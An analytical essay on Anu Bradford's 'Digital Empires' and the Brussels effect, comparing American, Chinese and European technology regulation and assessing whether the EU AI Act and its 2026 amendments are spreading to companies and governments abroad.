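# Anu Bradford's Digital Empires: The American, Chinese and European Models of Technology Regulation

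## What does Digital Empires argue?

*Digital Empires: The Global Battle to Regulate Technology* is a 2023 book by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, about how governments regulate the digital economy, from social media and search engines to personal data and artificial intelligence. Bradford was already known for the "Brussels effect", her term for the EU's power to shape rules and business practice worldwide by regulating its own market. The new book also covers the United States and China. The *Financial Times* named it among the best books of 2023, and within two years it had received more than a dozen reviews and hundreds of citations, according to Wentker and Tuchtfeld's *Digital Empires* (2025), the introduction to a journal symposium on the book.

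Bradford argues that three powers, the United States, China and the EU, have the means and the ambition to shape the digital world. Each regulates technology in its own way at home and spreads that approach abroad, so she calls them "digital empires". She uses the term as a metaphor, comparing them to the informal empires of the twentieth century, which exerted economic, military and cultural power over foreign societies without annexing them. Digital empires export companies, technologies and rules. Bradford rejects the familiar account in which the United States and China fight for technological supremacy and every other country has to pick a side. Some who hold that view expect a "splinternet", an internet split into a Chinese part and an American part. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, a 2023 essay drawn from the book, Bradford objects that the EU neither wants nor needs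 to choose between the two countries.

The book has three parts. The first gives a chapter each to the American, Chinese and European models, the second covers the conflicts between them, and the third covers how each power extends its influence. Most of Bradford's forecasts and recommendations are in the conclusion. *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* (Leblond, 2024) and *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (Tuchtfeld, 2025) both describe as odd the lack of a chapter on conflict between the EU and China.

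### The three models

Bradford calls the American approach the market-driven model. It prioritizes free speech, a free internet and innovation, and it gives government a small role on the grounds that intervention makes markets work less well and threatens individual liberty. On this view, Bradford writes, the state should step in only to protect national security. The characteristic law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. As Bradford explained to Justin Hendrix in the interview *Digital Empires* (2023), YouTube may remove a user's video or leave it up, and the law does not treat the company as the source of the content. The model also includes lenient antitrust enforcement and limited privacy protection.

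Bradford acknowledges that the American state never stayed out of the technology industry altogether. Money from the defence sector helped build the early industry. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that technology companies had helped American agencies with surveillance, though such companies have also gone to court to resist demands for data. More recently the government has restricted exports of advanced chips and spent heavily on making them. Bradford regards these measures as a real departure. In the essay, she reports the charge that the United States is now "playing Beijing's game".

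China's approach is the state-driven model. The government wants technological dominance and economic growth, as well as social stability and political control by the Communist Party. It therefore develops the internet as an industry and also uses it for surveillance, propaganda and censorship. The best-known tool is the Great Firewall, which blocks and filters online content on a large scale and led Google, Meta and Twitter to largely abandon the Chinese market. Under an implicit bargain that lasted for years, the state regulated Chinese technology companies lightly while they grew, and they did much of the monitoring and censoring of users on its behalf.

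In late 2020 the government began to change that bargain. Bradford lists the steps in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' interview *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023): new Anti-Monopoly Guidelines, limits on the personal data that mobile apps may collect, a Data Security Law, and many rules in 2021 for financial technology, e-commerce, private tutoring and gaming. She thinks officials wanted to reduce inequality, answer public anger at the platforms, regain control over companies that had grown large enough to rival the state, and push investment towards strategic sectors.

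China departs considerably from the "state-driven" label. American venture capital helped build its largest technology companies, so the market partly drove their growth. China also protects consumers against companies that exploit their data, and its 2021 privacy statute follows the European one in many respects. Bradford says the difference is that the Chinese statute leaves exceptions for state surveillance.

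Bradford calls the European approach the rights-driven model. It makes government responsible for steering the digital economy to protect fundamental rights, democracy and a fair market. China also gives the state a large role, but European law is meant to strengthen citizens against both companies and the state. According to Bradford, Americans tend to say that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy.

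Bradford's leading example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protected privacy, and the GDPR turns that protection into detailed duties for organisations that handle personal data. They must build data protection into their products from the start ("privacy by design") and assess the privacy impact of risky uses. People can ask for the deletion of data about them (the "right to be forgotten"), and regulators can impose fines. The law also restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on data transfers to the United States because American security agencies have broad access to data in private hands, as Cohen recounts in *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024).

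Europe departs from its own model too. The book records that governments in Greece, Hungary and Spain used spyware against political opponents. Mishra's (2024) *Review of Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* highlights the book's discussion of European industrial policy for semiconductors, batteries and AI. Bradford also grants that the GDPR has helped to entrench the companies it was supposed to restrain, because compliance costs small firms relatively more than large ones.

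Bradford's labels for the three models have many exceptions. Huq, in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), gives the fairest reading of them, which is that each names a central tendency, and Bradford's argument depends on whether she has picked the right ones. All three powers care about markets, state interests and rights, and the models describe which of these each power puts first when they conflict. A Chinese privacy law or an American chip subsidy therefore does not refute the scheme by itself, but it would be refuted if a power regularly settled its hardest trade-offs against its supposed priority.

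### How each power exports its model

The United States exerts influence abroad through private power, meaning the reach of its companies. Bradford cites WhatsApp's two billion users in 180 countries and Google's share of more than 86 percent of the desktop search market, even without the Chinese market. These services carry American assumptions about speech and commerce into other societies. American administrations from Clinton to Obama also helped the companies by pursuing an "internet freedom agenda", which urged other countries not to regulate technology companies or censor the internet.

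China exerts influence through infrastructure power. Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of its programme of overseas investment and construction, Chinese companies build 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and urban surveillance systems across Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe. China's influence grows after construction because later equipment has to work with the existing systems, Chinese vendors are usually the ones who can maintain them, and Chinese technical standards gradually become the default. It then becomes expensive for a country to change supplier.

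Governments often have good reasons to accept Chinese technology. Many need networks they could not otherwise afford. China's Export-Import Bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest in return for Pakistan choosing Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as its 5G supplier. Pakistan held no competitive tender. Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad dismissed American warnings about Huawei by asking what there was to spy on in his country. Authoritarian governments also want the surveillance technology itself.

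Western governments worry that Chinese technology companies pass data from their foreign operations to Beijing, and the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa illustrates why. China built and paid for the complex, and Huawei supplied most of its information technology. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that servers in the building had sent data to unknown servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from January 2012 to January 2017. A further search found microphones in desks and walls. China denied the report. The case is stronger evidence that the building was compromised than that Huawei was responsible, and Bradford concedes that such data transfers by Chinese companies are often difficult to prove. But she argues that the suspicion already affects where Huawei can do business.

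The EU has few technology giants and little cheap infrastructure to offer, so it relies on regulatory power. Companies that want access to its market must follow its rules, and many find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Foreign legislatures also copy the rules. The US, China and the EU can all have influence in the same country because each supplies something different. In many countries, people use American apps on Chinese-built networks under privacy laws that resemble Europe's.

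### Vertical and horizontal battles

Bradford calls conflicts between governments and the technology companies they regulate "vertical battles". In April 2021 China fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, and Alibaba announced the same day that it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". European and American regulators can expect years of litigation after such a decision, which bothers Bradford a good deal. For her, the open question is whether democratic governments can control technology companies, as Di Stefano (2025) notes in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, drawing on the end of the book.

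Companies can also be caught between governments. Google once accepted Chinese censorship rules to run its search engine in China. Bradford told Mercy Kuo in another interview titled *Digital Empires* (2023) that the company's customers, employees and shareholders in the United States revolted, and that it eventually withdrew its search business.

A horizontal battle is a conflict between governments over technology or its rules. The American campaign against Huawei is an example, although its immediate target is a company. The United States barred Huawei from American networks and pressed other countries to bar it from theirs, because it believed the company's expansion increased Chinese power.

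The two kinds of battle affect each other. American politicians who want to rein in their technology companies hesitate because weakening them might also weaken the United States against China. A vertical battle can also turn horizontal, as when European plans to tax American technology companies led to negotiations between countries over a tax treaty. Huq agrees that the tax dispute changed in this way, but not that the conflicts over chips or 5G did.

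These entanglements also restrain the parties. Governments want security and technological leadership, but their companies depend on one another's markets and supplies. Bradford therefore expects the conflict to alternate between escalation and de-escalation, and calls it "persistent, yet ultimately manageable".

### What Bradford predicts, and what she recommends

From this account Bradford draws four forecasts:

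- The American model will lose appeal, abroad and at home. Its companies succeeded so well that they provoked a backlash. She cites a 2020 survey in which 72 percent of American adults said that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics.
- Authoritarian governments will follow China, whose example suggests that a country can have innovation and growth without political freedom.
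- Democracies will move towards the European model. Nearly 150 countries had privacy laws by the time she wrote, most of them similar to the EU's, and she expected European rules on content, competition and AI to spread too.
- Conflict will continue without full decoupling, that is, without a complete separation of the American, Chinese and European technology economies. Semiconductor supply chains, for one, would cost far too much to duplicate.

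Digital Empires describes a digital world with two poles, in which democracies gather around European-style rules and autocracies around China. The United States must choose between siding with the EU and letting Chinese influence grow. Bradford thought it plausible that Americans would choose Europe, given the bills before Congress, the antitrust suits against Google and Meta, and the Biden administration's interest in cooperation among democracies.

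Bradford hedged this part of the forecast heavily. Lobbying, political dysfunction and fear of falling behind China might stop Congress from passing anything important on privacy, antitrust or content moderation. In that case, she wrote, the United States may keep its market-driven model while the rest of the world moves away from it, and American reformers would have to hope that European rules reached them through the Brussels effect. When Hendrix asked in October 2023 about a second Trump presidency, Bradford expected the hard line on China to continue but said that cooperation with the EU might partly break down. She was also unsure whether a coalition of democracies would hold, or whether it should include India and Brazil. Europe, meanwhile, enforced its ambitious laws poorly, which could make its victory "a hollow one".

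Bradford thinks the European model is the best of the three, because the American one is too permissive and the Chinese one too oppressive. She argues that a free market was only ever a means to economic and political freedom, and that a market controlled by a few giant companies no longer serves that purpose. She attributes Europe's shortage of technology giants less to regulation than to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and a weaker record than the United States in attracting foreign talent. She wants the United States and the EU to lead an alliance of democracies. According to Review of Democracy (2024), one of the book's central claims is that this alliance must offer undecided countries an affordable alternative to Chinese infrastructure.

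Reviewers disagree about how firmly Bradford predicts the future of technology regulation. Huq finds "a series of relatively confident and crisp predictions". Cohen praises her for avoiding easy forecasts and says that she "declines to predict winners and losers", yet also credits her with a confident prediction that Google, Meta and Amazon will change how they treat users outside Europe. Huq is right that Bradford commits herself to a direction, with autocracies moving away from the American model towards the Chinese one and democracies towards the European one, but Cohen is right that she leaves the final result open. Bradford told Hendrix that she meant the book as a warning and a call to action, and she makes the outcome depend on choices that legislators, regulators and companies had yet to make.

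## How do EU rules spread abroad, and is the AI Act spreading?

Bradford's forecast for Europe rests on a theory she had published a decade earlier. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) identified the conditions under which EU rules come to govern business in other countries. She argued that no other jurisdiction could exert this influence alone across so many fields, from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. A 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*, extended the argument. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, an account of the article, explains that the rules spread through markets, a process Bradford calls "unilateral regulatory globalization". The EU does this without negotiating agreements or threatening sanctions, the usual ways governments spread rules.

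### The five conditions

For its rules to spread abroad, a regulating power needs a market large enough that foreign companies would rather accept its rules than give up its customers. It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write good rules and enforce them. A large market does not guarantee that capacity, and the Revue Européenne du Droit stresses that a state has to decide to build it. Finally, it needs the will to adopt strict rules, because a company that wants a single worldwide standard will usually choose the strictest. The United States has a large enough market but, on this account, lacks the will to adopt strict rules.

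The rules must also apply to inelastic targets, which cannot move away to escape them. Capital can move to a country with lighter regulation, but consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to Europeans must follow European law. The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that making separate versions of a product for different markets is impossible or too costly. Most of the dispute about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, concerns this condition.

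Suppose a company sells hiring software worldwide, and the EU adopts a rule that requires extra testing. The company wants to stay in the EU, so it will build a compliant version and must choose what to sell elsewhere. Following the rule outside the EU too would cost it 3 million euros in testing and lost features. If building and maintaining a second, non-compliant version would cost 5 million, the company saves 2 million by selling the EU version everywhere, and the EU rule becomes its global standard. If the second version would cost only 1 million, the company saves 2 million by selling both versions, and the rule doesn't affect customers outside the EU. The cost of complying within the EU affects whether the company serves that market, but not what it sells elsewhere, because a company that stays in the EU pays that cost either way.

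Both figures can change. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a forecast written while the AI Act was still a proposal, points out that customers outside the EU may take EU compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product. If the extra sales cut the rule's net cost outside the EU from 3 million to half a million, a second version costing 1 million would no longer be worth making. The paper also explains that a second version is expensive when a rule affects a basic feature, because developers have to split the product early in its development and then maintain two sets of technology. A rule about a label or a form is much easier to confine to one region.

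Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to apply an EU rule outside the EU. A de jure Brussels effect occurs when governments outside the EU pass laws that resemble EU law. The de facto effect can encourage the de jure one, because once exporters follow the EU rule everywhere, a similar law at home costs them little extra.

*Digital Empires* adds a political motive for adopting EU-style rules. Other democracies imitate Europe because the American model has lost credibility. Once enough countries have adopted laws like the GDPR, Bradford writes, a government finds it harder to justify a different approach.

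Huq separates two predictions that this argument conflates. Distrust of American companies might lead countries to regulate more, or to adopt the EU's particular rules, and evidence that they are regulating more does not show that they are copying the EU. He also doubts that the distrust exists, since neither Facebook nor Google was losing market share abroad. That objection is weaker, because people can keep using a service that they want their government to restrain.

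### The GDPR as evidence

Bradford's strongest example is the GDPR. Before the law took effect, Meta chose to extend its protections to all 2.2 billion of the company's users. Google revised its privacy policy worldwide and told users it was doing so because of the European law. Apple carries out the GDPR's required privacy assessments for all its products, and Microsoft builds its products around the law's principle of privacy by design. As evidence of influence on governments, Bradford relies on a count of nearly 150 national privacy laws.

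Cohen accepts this logic for hardware. When the EU made Apple give up its proprietary connector, the company switched to the standard USB-C port worldwide. But she argues that online services are different because companies can reconfigure them for one region at relatively low cost. She thinks the GDPR has not meaningfully changed how companies design and implement privacy policies for people outside Europe. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires them to work with rival services and let users take their data elsewhere, but the companies made those changes only for European users.

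Bradford and Cohen partly describe different parts of the same products. Engineers assess privacy while they design a product, often before anyone has decided which customers will get it, so the results tend to reach everyone. A right to move one's data works through account settings, which a company can switch on for one continent. Meta's decision is the weakest of Bradford's examples, since promising equal protection does not prove that the company provides it. The GDPR's wording has certainly spread. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies offering language models, the technology behind chatbots, still use GDPR terms in their privacy policies.

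It can be hard to decide which laws count as similar to the GDPR. Bradford presents California's privacy law as strongly influenced by it. Cohen, drawing on the legal scholars Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and Bill McGeveran, replies that the Californian law requires people to opt out of data sharing if they don't want it, and gives them no enforceable right to limit the collection or processing of their data. It also gives its regulator no real authority to impose privacy by design. Most other American states with privacy laws adopted weaker versions that industry had proposed.

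Huq thinks a foreign law's resemblance to an EU law is poor evidence of EU power, because countries borrow from one another in many areas of policy and the EU gains little when another legislature copies its text. But he grants that the GDPR's limits on data transfers gave foreign governments an incentive to strengthen their own laws, and some did. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, so copying it doesn't give a country comparable access to Europe.

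### Why not a Beijing effect?

Huq asks why a "Beijing effect" should not be stronger than the Brussels effect, if a large market lets a regulator set the world's rules. China is the world's largest trading power and makes about 35 percent of the world's manufactured goods. German companies invested about $11 billion there in 2023. By February 2024, only ten European countries had banned Huawei's 5G equipment, despite an intense American campaign. Producers who adapt to Chinese rules might be expected to follow them in other markets too.

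Bradford's conditions explain much of why companies don't apply Chinese rules worldwide, since market size is only one of them. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies often sell separate products in China already. These companies have paid for the second version and have no reason to extend Chinese rules to other customers. China can still influence other countries when its companies export what they build for their home market, or when governments that share the Communist Party's aims copy its laws. Cohen points out that by 2024 other countries were seriously debating two features of China's AI rules, labels on AI-generated content and quality controls on the data used to train models.

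This answer creates a problem for Bradford's argument that European rules spread abroad. Huq observes that companies can now easily locate their users and offer each country a different version of a service. If this keeps Chinese rules from spreading, it can do the same to European ones. Huq also imagines a small state that must choose between a European privacy rule and Chinese subsidies for its networks, and doubts that it would often choose the rule.

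### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

European leaders hoped to repeat the success of the GDPR. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called for a GDPR for AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* observes that EU policymakers have consciously adopted the logic of the Brussels effect when presenting their policies.

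The Act, which the European Union amended in 2026, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, credit and healthcare, face the strictest requirements, including risk management, record-keeping and standards for accuracy and security. Limited-risk systems face light rules, such as having to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and the rest face minimal ones.

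Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document their models, and if a model poses "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how to comply. Fines for the most serious breaches of the Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

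These duties also apply to companies based outside Europe. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects that they fall heavily on American companies, the leading suppliers of AI to the EU.

Bradford predicted in 2023 that the Act would reach even further, through data. She wrote that anyone who trained an AI system on European data would have to obey the Act, even outside Europe, unless they retrained the system without that data. Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, does not support this. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are, and to deployers (organisations that use AI systems) in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere when someone uses their system's output in the EU, and to importers,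 distributors and some product manufacturers. None of these criteria depends on where the training data came from. Another version of *Article 2 Scope*, which includes the 2026 amendment, has the same wording.

A company could therefore train a model on European text, sell it only in Brazil and have no obligations under the AI Act, provided nobody used the model's output in the EU. (The GDPR might still restrict how the company gathered personal data.) Bradford was writing before the EU adopted the Act, and a weaker version of her claim still holds. A developer that sells in both places must comply in Europe, and may find it too expensive to train a second model for Brazil. This is ordinary non-divisibility, which doesn't depend on whether the model was trained on European text.

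Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this legal reach as one kind of Brussels effect, distinct from imitation by foreign legislatures. It also differs from Bradford's de facto effect. For example, the law may require a company in Chicago to follow the Act for its European customers, and the de facto effect begins when the company treats its Chicago customers the same way.

### Are companies applying the Act outside Europe?

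Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect at some companies, most likely large American ones with high-risk systems. Official estimates put such systems at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They considered medical devices and some software for managing workers strong candidates, and credit scoring and government systems weaker ones because their markets are more regional. They also thought developers of large general models might build in European requirements so that any product based on the model would meet them.

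The most favourable evidence so far that the Act is spreading comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed data on 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But only 13 percent of the full sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those mentioned the Act, which is about 200 companies. Fewer than 100 of them, or roughly 3 percent of the sample, were from outside the EU.

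The Act can bind foreign companies that do business in Europe, so some of these companies may have to follow it, although Hajdari's article says that they have no legal obligation to do so. American companies are the largest national group among them, and many do substantial business in Europe. Companies can also cite the Act without changing their products. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions. The foundation itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, uses the same data to argue that the effect may be recovering, but acknowledges that some American companies answered earlier EU laws with Europe-only versions of their products.

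Privacy policies show even fewer signs of the Act. In the 2025 study of language-model providers, only the French company Mistral explicitly referred to it, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, since a privacy policy is not the obvious place to explain how a company tests its models.

Companies that can treat Europe separately at little cost can also delay products or remove features there. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* reports a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. Sixty percent reported late access to the most advanced models. Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act cannot explain all of this. Still, the late access suggests that suppliers can treat Europe differently from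 their other markets when they want to.

The cost of keeping a separate version for each market depends on which part of the product a duty affects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems in which they stored and processed data, which left them no economic reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. He adds that an AI model can stay identical in every market while the paperwork changes, with full documentation and risk assessments for European customers and the minimum for everyone else. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive and the Code a global baseline for the companies that sign it.

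The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models if European rules eventually require changes to the models themselves. A de facto effect is therefore most plausible for the safety of those models and least plausible for documentation. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all aligned themselves with at least parts of the Code. It is still hard to tell how much of their testing they would have done anyway. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media, and the evidence from companies supports this.

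### Are other countries copying the Act?

In 2023 Bradford named Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries moving towards European digital regulation. She meant digital regulation in general, but the list is useful for testing whether the same is happening with AI. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules relevant to general-purpose AI, as of 30 July 2026, in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU.

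South Korea has come closest to the EU. Its Framework Act of 2025 and a 2026 decree require AI businesses across the economy to assess and manage risk. In the sample, only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold or an official designation to decide which models the law covers. But the Korean law does not mention any of the catastrophic risks that European rules address, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system.

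The other four are further from the AI Act. Brazil's 2023 AI bill would place mandatory duties on providers, but it has not passed. Brazil's binding rules on risk assessment cover AI used by the courts and synthetic material in election campaigns. Australia's binding rule applies to suppliers of internet services, not model developers. Japan relies on guidance, but an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so it may have more force than its legal form suggests.

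Canada once seemed likely to imitate the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's approach. It included Canada because lawmakers there had been working on a bill since 2022. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in Canada to assess the risks of general-purpose AI. Their Canadian interviewee did not expect an economy-wide law, and said the country's voluntary code had little influence because the major developers had not signed it.

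Chile has made the most direct attempt to copy the AI Act, with a government bill that an expert there described as closely modelled on it. Academics, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills that would impose duties on providers, but neither bill has passed.

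In the United States, Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024 that Huq describes as similar in style to the EU's, because it sorts AI by the scale of possible harm and imposes duties in advance. Colorado thus borrowed the European technique of grading risks instead of following the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which began from a list of rights and was, on its face, more rights-driven.

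Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Except in South Korea, governments had adopted the EU's high-risk category but not its separate class of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look unusually complete, and their focus on general-purpose AI could hide imitation elsewhere. Within those limits, the Act's terms have spread much further than its obligations. As Siegmann and Anderljung expected, governments have used the Act as a model for drafting, but few of the resulting bills have become law.

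Some of the hesitation is about whether the Act suits other countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Act has gained influence as a model in developing countries, but that critics think it poorly matches local norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. CEPA thinks a single notorious AI failure, such as a death caused by an autonomous vehicle, could still change the politics, because legislators in a hurry would have the Act as a ready template.

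## Do the three models describe how AI is governed now?

While other governments were deciding whether to copy the AI Act, the United States, China and the EU all changed their own AI policies. In each of Bradford's models, a power puts one aim first, so the best test of the model is a case where that aim conflicts with another. Since 2023, each power has faced such a conflict over AI. The United States has had to weigh fast development against safety rules, China capable chatbots against censorship, and the EU fundamental rights against competitiveness.

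### The United States

Under the market-driven model, the federal government would mostly leave AI developers alone and step in only for national security. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went somewhat further. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government and directed agencies to address problems such as discrimination by algorithms. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and released his AI Action Plan that July. In *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025), an essay for the *New York Times*, Bradford summarizes the thinking behind the plan as the belief that the benefits of American supremacy in AI outweigh the risks of leaving it ungoverned.

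The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband funding. Blocking state regulation fits the market-driven model, but the Senate vote suggests that the model describes the White House better than American politics as a whole.

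Bradford attributes the lack of binding federal rules to the companies' political strength. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026), an article for the French journal *Politique étrangère*, she writes that they have fended off regulation by presenting themselves as indispensable in the race against China. A legislature that spares them for this reason is concerned with state power, whereas the government in her original model holds back because it thinks intervention harms markets and liberty.

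In 2026 the White House asked for safety measures. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The market-driven model explains the form of the Accord, since the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire their own auditors. It explains less well why an administration that had treated safety rules as an obstacle wanted an Accord.

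Other American authorities have turned to laws that predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission is using its ordinary consumer protection power over unfair and deceptive practices. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

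These cases largely fit the market-driven model, because the authorities act after a suspected harm and rely on general law, whereas the AI Act imposes duties in advance. But the suits also test the limits of Section 230, one of the model's foundations. It shields companies from liability for what users post, but may not protect a company whose own chatbot wrote the harmful text.

Export controls on advanced chips are harder to fit into the three models. In Bradford's 2026 account, they are meant to keep American chips out of Chinese AI that might be used as a weapon against the United States or its allies. They protect a large lead, with American companies controlling about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10 percent. The market-driven model always made an exception for national security, so the controls alone don't refute it. But the US government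 also subsidizes chip factories and restricts investment, and Bradford told the technology consultancy Sogeti that it has even taken equity stakes. If officials treat the whole AI industry as a security matter, the exception covers almost anything they do, and the model no longer predicts much.

The theorist Nick Srnicek offers another reading in *Silicon Empires*, reviewed in Public Seminar (2026). He thinks the United States has replaced its old consensus on free trade and free data flows with a nationalism that relies on state intervention, partly because AI companies now need so much land and water. In his view, the state intervenes largely for the companies' benefit, which would explain how one administration can cut rules for AI developers and still involve itself deeply in their industry.

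### China

The state-driven model predicts that China will promote AI for growth and strategic strength, but will not let it loosen the Communist Party's control. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, largely fit this prediction. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The rules do not cover systems that companies or research institutes develop but do not offer to the public, so laboratories can work more freely.

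The party's aims of growth and control conflict over training data. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, and Bradford points out that Chinese developers have to restrict that text to satisfy the censors. She thinks this gives American companies an advantage in generative AI. The party has called powerful AI a national priority and still accepts this handicap, which is good evidence that Bradford is right to rank control above growth among its aims.

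The same rules require developers to respect intellectual property and protect users' personal information. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. The EU's comparable duty began eleven months later. In the New York Times essay, Bradford cites the protection of intellectual property as a sign that Beijing wants safety, fairness and transparency as well as censorship, and doesn't regard rules as an obstacle to innovation.

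Bradford is right that China's rules do more than serve state control. A label helps someone recognize a faked video of a relative asking for money. But the hidden mark also identifies the service that produced the content, which could help the authorities trace a political joke. Chinese users gain much more protection against companies than against the state. Bradford distinguished Chinese from European privacy law in the same way.

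Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Bradford writes that Chinese AI companies now supply the basis for more applications worldwide than their American rivals, which usually keep their models closed. The state-driven model of regulation does not obviously predict this. Beijing cannot censor a model after a developer in another country has downloaded and altered it. A downloaded model is also a weaker form of infrastructure power than a 5G network, because it does not tie its user to a Chinese supplier. Commercial strategy seems to matter as much as policy. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

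On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft fits Bradford's state-driven model well, because it keeps the commercial benefits of open models and lets officials decide which of the most valuable technologies may be exported. It also resembles the American chip controls, although those restrict hardware.

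### The European Union's new timetable

The rights-driven model predicts that the EU will accept some cost to its companies to protect people's rights. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, tested that willingness. The EU adopted the part on AI in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

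The Act now has this timetable:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
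| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Omnibus changed what the Act covers as well as its dates. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on its adoption, machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, but the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery. The Commission can also limit how far the Act applies to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts where other laws already have similar rules. Yet the Omnibus also added the ban on AI-generated sexual images, which restricts companies to protect people's dignity and privacy.

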